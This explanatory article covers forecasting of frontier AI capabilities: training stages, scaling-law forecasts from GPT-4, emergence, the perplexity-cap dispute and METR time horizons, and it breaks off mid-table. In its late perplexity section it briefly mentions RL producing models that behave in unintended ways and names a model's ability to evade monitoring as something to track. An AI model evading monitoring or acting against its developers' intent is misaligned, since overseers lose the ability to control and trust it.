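# Forecasting the capabilities of future AI systems when their development is uncertain

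## What a capability forecast predicts and why the training path matters

Capability forecasting means estimating what AI models will be able to do. Forecasters usually focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and especially on the successor model, the next one a developer will train or release after its current best. They extrapolate from smaller training runs and trends in test results, ask experts, or model how AI research proceeds. Each method relies on assumptions about the development path, which is the compute (the amount of calculation), data, algorithms and training methods that will go into the next model. Outsiders seldom know this path, and the developer may not have settled it yet.

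### How developers make a frontier model

Pretraining comes first and has usually taken most of the compute. The model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its larger model, which has 1.6 trillion adjustable parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. More data, more parameters or a more efficient design at this stage gives the successor wider knowledge and a better base for later training.

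Many developers now add a midtraining stage, in which the model reads long documents similar to the work it will later do. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) isolated the effect of this stage. They trained one copy of a pretrained model on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code repositories and records of software changes, then fine-tuned both that copy and an unchanged one on the same worked examples. On a test of repairing real software in several programming languages, the midtrained copy scored 62.8% and the other 55.8%. A forecaster who didn't know about the midtraining could have missed this seven-point gain. The team also found that quick tests on the base model did not predict scores after fine-tuning well enough to guide its own choices.

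The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. DeepSeek trained separate specialists this way for mathematics, coding, agent work and other domains, then trained a single model to imitate them all. This step replaced the mixed RL phase of DeepSeek's earlier models, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. A trend line through the older models would not have predicted this change from one model to the next.

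RL can also improve models when pretraining doesn't change. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from later training alone. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues noted in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3. A forecaster who counted only pretraining compute would have predicted a lull. Forecasters who took RL seriously could instead overestimate its effect. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had thought it plausible that bigger RL runs would bring models to eight-hour software tasks by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jump.

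After training ends, a user can still get better answers by letting the model reason for longer. This does not fully replace training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that RL lets a model complete tasks that it could not have completed before, however long it reasoned. But the amount of reasoning changes scores a great deal, and more does not always help. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. Price also affects what a model can be used for. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five to ten times a year. At the fast end, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 within two years.

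The last ingredient is the software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold. It lets the model work as an agent by supplying tools, storing notes and feeding back the results of each action. When ARC Prize ran Astra a second time with a harness that preserved the model's private reasoning between moves, its score at maximum effort rose from 62.7% to 98.6%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar, earlier gain for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after the company retained the model's reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it.

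Giving a model tools can improve its performance more than updating the model does. On a chart-reading test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 36.6% and 84.2%. The update raised the score by six points without tools and two points with them, while tools raised each model's score by more than forty points.

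DeepSeek is unusually open for a frontier developer. Anthropic says it trained Fable 5.1 on a proprietary mix of internet text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". It doesn't say how much data or compute it used, or how training was split between pretraining and RL. A forecaster trying to predict the next Claude model has to guess at nearly everything described in the preceding paragraphs.

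### Four questions inside one forecast

"AI will be able to do this by December" can mean that by then a developer could train a system that does it, that such a system will exist inside a company, that outsiders will be able to measure the capability, or that the public will be able to use it.

What a developer could train depends on its choices as well as on chips, money and known methods. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research compute goes to experiments and other work. Two companies with equal resources can therefore put very different amounts of compute into their next model. A company can also make one unusually large training run without being able to repeat the increase a year later.

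Companies also have models that they have not released. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI had an internal model with gold-medal-level performance at the most prestigious mathematics competition, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that it would stay unreleased for months. A forecast that OpenAI would reach that level by August was therefore correct only if it counted internal models. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, the company's staff had an early version of that model on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published its test results on 7 April without making the model generally available. The forum post *Model access for third parties* argues that such lags may stretch to several months and that some later models may never be released to the public.

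A system's measured capabilities can also differ from its actual ones. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 in-house, and outside evaluators see only the versions and settings to which the company grants access. Even an evaluator with full access can run out of hard tasks, and scores then stop rising though the system may still be improving.

The capabilities available to the public are narrower still. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with extra blocks on dangerous biology and cybersecurity work, and gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, for the model without production safeguards. The version that OpenAI launched refuses to write such attacks. Release dates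 depend on company policy and, since 2026, on government review as well, so public releases can slow down while training speeds up. A trend fitted to release dates therefore can't be read as a trend in training.

### How forecasters state and score a forecast

Many forecasts concern a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured as the working time a human expert needs. The evaluation organisation METR estimates time horizons from a set of mostly software tasks.

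A point forecast is a single number. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. An interval forecast gives a range and a probability. Cotra's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th was about 40, which left a 60% chance that the result would fall between them. A month later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low. A new model had a time horizon of around 12 hours, and Cotra's guess for December was now above 100, which would be well outside the interval. One miss proves little about a forecaster, though, because even a well-calibrated 80th percentile should turn out too low one time in five.

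A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens. Greenblatt calculated in August 2025 that if time horizons kept doubling every 170 days, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The calculation can be correct even if the doubling time changes, so a fair scorer first checks whether the condition was met.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Establishing this takes many forecasts. Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about particular cases, because someone can be well calibrated by giving the long-run average for every question.

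The Brier score rewards forecasts for being both calibrated and informative. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

An out-of-sample test checks a method on models or dates that the forecaster did not use to fit it. Khatri and colleagues ran a neat one on RL. They described the share of problems a model solves, R, as a function of RL compute, C:

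R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of a training run, extended it to 100,000, and then let the run continue. The later results were close to the extended curve.

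This is a good result, but the model, the data and the training recipe all stayed fixed. When Khatri and colleagues changed the recipe by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling, A, rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led at small scale fell behind at large scale. Even a perfect fit to the old recipe can therefore give the wrong ceiling for the next model.

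### One model, two paths

Suppose a model has a two-hour time horizon and its developer is on one of two paths. The horizon doubles every four months on the fast path and every seven months on the slow path. After t months, the horizon is 2 × 2^(t/d) hours, where d is the doubling time in months. The middle row of the table shows the forecast of someone who cannot tell which path the developer is on and uses the average doubling time, 5.5 months.

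| Doubling time | After 4 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.0 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |
| 5.5 months (the average) | 3.3 hours | 9.1 hours | 41 hours |
| 7 months | 3.0 hours | 6.6 hours | 22 hours |

After a year, the average gives about nine hours, which neither path produces. There is also no single correct way to average. The mean of the two final horizons is 11.3 hours, while averaging the growth rates gives 10.2 hours.

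A single estimate can mislead someone who has to act on it. Suppose a company will tighten its safeguards if models reach eight-hour tasks within a year, and the forecaster thinks the fast path is 40% likely. The nine-hour estimate implies that models will reach the threshold, but on the more probable path they fall short. A more useful forecast would be "a 40% chance of about 16 hours and a 60% chance of about 6.6", with some spread around each figure. This gives the company a 40% chance that models will reach the threshold. By the forecaster's own beliefs, that answer has an expected Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.60 for a flat yes.

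These doubling times are close to real ones. Greenblatt reported about 135 days (four and a half months) for 2025, against roughly 210 days (seven months) over the longer record. He also noted that the 2025 figures would fit a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to nearly the old pace. Whether the fast rate continues then depends on what caused the jump. If the cause was a tenfold increase in RL compute, the developer cannot repeat that many times. Khatri and colleagues cite an RL run at DeepSeek that used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. From there, one tenfold increase would bring RL to 37.5% of pretraining compute, and a second would bring it to nearly four times pretraining compute. If the cause was a better method, further gains may follow.

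Waiting for data helps less than one would hope because the early difference between the two paths is small compared with the measurement uncertainty. After four months, the paths differ by only one hour (4 versus 3), while METR's 12-hour estimate for the model that changed Cotra's mind had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Information about the training path could distinguish the two cases sooner than the scores do, but developers tend not to share it.

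### Are the trends regular enough?

Some forecasters think that changes in training methods should not worry anyone much, because the industry has changed its methods repeatedly and the long-run trends have continued. Greenblatt observed that 2025 brought no leap in capabilities despite a great increase in RL and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and he forecast a similar pace over the next year or two. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), makes a similar argument about Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to be ahead of trend on coding and agent work. Todd argues that a single data point barely changes the best estimate of a trend, and that an unusually large training run may only have brought later gains forward. On this view, many laboratories try many methods at once and their failures and breakthroughs largely cancel out, so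 a forecaster does better to extend the long-run trend with a fairly narrow interval than to react to rumours about the next training run.

Others think the smooth line is partly an illusion. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic), each of which began with a step up in usefulness. It recommends judging each era separately rather than drawing one continuous trend. The shifting ceilings in RL could produce such steps. Cotra adds that the measured time horizon could also jump suddenly. People can split a month-long project into shorter pieces, so teams of agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might manage far larger projects. Cotra thought that splitting projects this way would probably not work fully, but in February 2026 could no longer find "any solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule out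 the full automation of AI research soon. Cotra put the chance of it by the end of the year at about 10%. Forecasters who hold this view want wide intervals and explicit conditions, and they expect to revise both whenever a developer changes how it trains.

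## GPT-4: predicting a model's performance from smaller training runs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that GPT-4 was too big to tune by trial and error. The company's engineers therefore developed training methods that behaved consistently at very different scales, used them to train small models, and extrapolated from the results. They published two successful forecasts, of how well GPT-4 would predict text and how often it would solve programming problems. These are still some of the best evidence that anyone can predict a frontier model's performance in advance, although the engineers had the advantage of knowing how GPT-4 would be developed, since they had decided that themselves.

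### The loss forecast

Both forecasts rely on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to the compute, data or parameters used in training. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the error of language models falls along smooth curves as these inputs grow over many orders of magnitude.

Researchers call this error the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator does the same for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called cross-entropy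 or log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured loss on code from its own internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. It trained a series of small models, none with more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this curve to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute. The constant a sets how much of the loss compute can remove, and b, which is negative, sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute increases. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from the run. GPT-4's final loss fell on the predicted curve.

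OpenAI didn't publish its constants, but invented ones can show how the method works. Let GPT-4's compute be 1, and let L = 0.5C^(−0.05) + 1.2.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 1.91 |
| 0.01 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 1.65 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above 1.2, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before. The prediction also depends on the choice of formula. If OpenAI had left out c and drawn a plain power law through the top two rows, it would have predicted a loss of 1.67 for GPT-4 instead of 1.70. The difference is only 0.03, but on the true curve, lowering the loss from 1.70 to 1.67 would take more than three times GPT-4's compute.

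Like the RL curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted, this curve describes a single training recipe. If a developer changes the data, the design of the network or the way it adjusts the parameters during training, the earlier small runs no longer lie on the same curve as the big one. In the invented example, suppose OpenAI had finished its small runs and then found a better mix of data that made each unit of compute achieve as much as three had before. GPT-4 would have come out at about 1.67, and the forecast of 1.70 would have been wrong even though the curve fitted the small runs perfectly.

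A developer can keep its small runs comparable to the large one by fixing the training method, or by repeating the small runs whenever the method changes. Outsiders can do neither. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method out of its report, so nobody outside the company could have repeated the forecast even after the model came out. The evidence also comes from one large run by one company, which published its prediction together with the result. A company whose forecast had missed would have had less reason to publish it.

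### The coding forecast

Loss is easy to forecast partly because it is less noisy than other measures, but few people care about loss itself. So OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. It registered the predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before training began. This time the small models were trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

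The engineers worked with the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. They found approximately this relationship:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

P is a set of problems, E_P is the average over that set, and α and k are positive constants. With invented values of α = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the left-hand side would fall from 1.99 at a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to 0.5 at full compute. The typical pass rate (strictly, a geometric mean) would rise from 14% to 61%. A gradual change in the logarithm can therefore mean a large increase in the number of programs that work.

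OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well the small models had done on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the rest. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI's forecast covered only problems that every model solved at least once when it had enough attempts. If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero and the logarithm is infinite. The method can therefore predict how a weak ability will get stronger but not when a missing one will appear, and the missing ones are often the most important to someone worried about dangerous capabilities.

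A trend across smaller models can also reverse in a larger one. Hindsight Neglect is a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which bigger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given its odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite. Accuracy fell as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI doesn't say that it forecast GPT-4's performance on this task, but extrapolating from the smaller models would have suggested that GPT-4 would do worse than they did.

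GPT-4's best-known result was its score on a simulated bar exam, which was around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5's was around the bottom 10%. The report does not describe an advance forecast of this result. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

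Some abilities may appear abruptly even if the loss falls smoothly as models get larger. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models' scores, which would make OpenAI's approach useless for the capabilities people most want to know about.

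Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. For example, if a model doing a sum with a ten-digit answer gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its success rate is p^10 when only a perfect answer counts.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
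|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column could rise steadily with compute while the right column stays near zero for a long time, then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers to give partial credit, the sudden improvement became gradual. OpenAI's use of logarithms has a similar effect, since the logarithm of p^10 is ten times the logarithm of p.

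This is a good answer to the claim that something strange happens inside large models, but a weaker one to the claim that large models can surprise people. An accountant has little use for a total with nine of ten digits correct, so the jump is real to them. Predicting it requires measuring p on smaller models and knowing roughly how many steps the task takes. For tasks like running a company's network or planning an experiment, nobody has a clear count of the steps or a success rate for each one.

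Even ordinary test scores are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces the problem in multiple-choice tests to the probability that models place on wrong answers. Suppose two models both give the correct answer a probability of 30%. The first spreads the rest as 25%, 25% and 20%, so it picks the correct answer. The second puts 45% on one wrong answer, so it picks that one. Their loss on the correct answer is identical, but only the first model scores a point. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how probability will move among the wrong answers, which a scaling law for the loss doesn't show.

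The argument over emergence has mostly narrowed. Many sudden jumps in capability have an underlying quantity that changes smoothly, and a developer that measures this quantity can sometimes forecast the jump. But no general formula predicts what a model can do from its loss.

### What thousands of finished models can predict

Outsiders can't run OpenAI's experiment, but they can study the models that developers have already released. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined how high a score developers can reach from a given amount of pretraining compute, using the post-training methods of the day. It covered about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026, many of them different post-trained versions of the same base model. Scores for about 5,000 came from existing evaluations, and the team tested the other 2,000 or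 so itself.

An average would mix good post-training with bad, and the single best score might be a fluke. The team therefore estimated the 98th percentile, a line that 98% of the models with a given amount of compute should fall on or below. It fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The team did not allow β to be negative, so the curve never falls as compute increases. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, to keep the curve near the top of the scores.

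For a base model pretrained with 10^24 calculations, the curve gives attainable scores of 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions; 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark; and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The other benchmarks were BBH and MuSR, which mostly test reasoning, and MMLU-Pro, which tests broad academic knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the curves on later models. They divided a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. They measured coverage error, the difference between the share of later models under the curve and the intended 98%. The error stayed within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR). In mathematics, too many newer models scored above the curve, and the curve kept moving up over time.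 IFEval showed a milder version of the same problem in the earliest comparison.

This is useful, but an error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. Only 2% of models should be above the line, so an error that size can mean that twice as many are above it as intended. Coverage also doesn't measure how far above the line those models are. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve, so accounting for compute helped, though not enormously by this measure.

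The test was also much easier than OpenAI's. Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, and the later periods lasted three months each. OpenAI predicted the performance of a model with a thousand times more compute than anything in its sample. A new frontier model will often use more compute than any earlier model, in which case forecasters have to extend the curve beyond the data.

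Post-training probably explains the trouble with mathematics. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on hard mathematics and IFEval, where better methods therefore have more room to raise scores without extra pretraining compute. The team warns that a new kind of recipe could lift the whole boundary, and that forecasters would find out only when too many new models scored above it. RL for reasoning is the kind of change that could do this.

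### The dispute over perplexity

In 2023 OpenAI could infer a good deal about the finished model from a forecast of its loss. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its RL stage, so most of the ability the exams measured seemed to come from pretraining. By 2026 this assumption was no longer safe, and it became the centre of a public disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic.

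On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, remeasured on code from OpenAI's codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a huge amount of data. He concluded that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

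Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" but didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

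In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to Pachocki's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall of that size would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

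The chart plots loss against date rather than training compute, so it doesn't show whether the break came from OpenAI moving further along an old scaling curve with bigger runs or finding a recipe with a better curve. The cause affects how long the faster rate can last. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would make it much easier to tell the two explanations apart.

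Measurement could also explain some of the break. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If one tokenizer cuts a file into 100 tokens and another cuts it into 90, two models that predict the whole file equally well will have different losses per token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that OpenAI's newer models do better on the test simply because models are now trained on more code. Mowshowitz doubted that the acceleration was an artefact, though OpenAI had acknowledged that its test set was small.

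The post also contains a forecast by Pachocki, who expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which would take five or six months to reach from 0.76 at the recent rate. The timing is fairly easy to check, but the capabilities are harder to check because "transformative" doesn't name a task that a model will pass or fail. Pachocki matched the breakthroughs in mathematics to a loss of 0.76 after they had happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

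Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's answer on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan released Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objected that a limit based on loss would miss everything that reinforcement learning adds later.

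The figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the point well. The index in the table is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index scores come from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). The losses come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post by 极客慢生活.

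| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. 极客慢生活 reports that Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own models. The index rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again with almost no change in loss.

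According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also argued that a company could cheat by adjusting its training, at almost no cost, so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Loss can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity will not always favour the more accurate of two models, because confident mistakes raise it so much. Suppose that one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%. Its loss is 0.50. Another model answers 85% correctly but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is 0.70, considerably worse than the first model's, even though it is more accurate.

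Kaplan still objected that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan wanted developers to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

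Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether used models with public weights to try to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated each base model's loss in a way that didn't depend on the tokenizer, then fitted the Epoch index to that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52% (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving overall. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on ordinary web text instead of code, which is some evidence against Ord's worry.

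Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models, but is not confident that it does. The 19 models also come from a period when developers could freely improve both pretraining and RL. Under a cap, developers would presumably move money and researchers into RL, which could make progress at a fixed loss faster than it was in this sample. Progress could also slow down if additional RL on the same base model starts to yield smaller gains.

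## METR's time horizon: extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning and better tools. METR's time horizon includes both, because METR tests finished models and estimates how long a task they can complete. METR doesn't need to know how developers trained their models, so it can put models from every company on one chart, and anyone can extend the trend line. But extending the line assumes that developers will keep finding improvements as quickly as they did in the period it covers, and much of the argument over the chart is about whether they will.

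### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks of very different lengths. A person takes about three seconds to choose which of four files is a shell script, a minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and about an hour to write a script that converts data from one format to another. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt.

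METR measures how long the tasks take by paying skilled people to do them. In the first study, these people averaged about five years of relevant experience, and their attempts totaled 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half. When METR has no valid human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

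David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explained why it measures tasks by length in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, yet they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein wanted a measure that set expertise aside and was closer to the number of actions a task requires.

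METR then has each model attempt every task several times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%, to the results. A note on modelling choices by METR (2026) gives the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes humans, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

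Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, the curve gives these chances of success:

| Task length for a human | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 80% |
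| 2 hours | 70% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 22% |

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

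METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and draws a straight line through them. A straight line on this chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons. The exponential growth therefore comes from the data rather than from how METR fits the curves.

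### The doubling time gets shorter

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend and predicted a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had few models to test this with.

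METR revised the tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the total to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, although METR had human times for only five of those 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on where the line started:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
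| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the first row combines their old results with new results for later ones.

Each row shows a faster pace than the one above it, which is decent evidence that progress accelerated. The estimates also differ between the columns, mostly because METR changed the tasks it used to test the same models. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the post-2023 doubling time shortened by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers them better overall.

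Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. On these tasks, the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is almost twice as fast as the original trend and falls between the January estimates of 131 and 89 days.

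### Three forecasts from Claude Opus 4.5

A forecaster in early 2026 could have started from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and used any of the three doubling times in METR's revision:

| Doubling time | After 2.5 months | After 4.5 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 7.0 hours | 8.6 hours | 19 hours |
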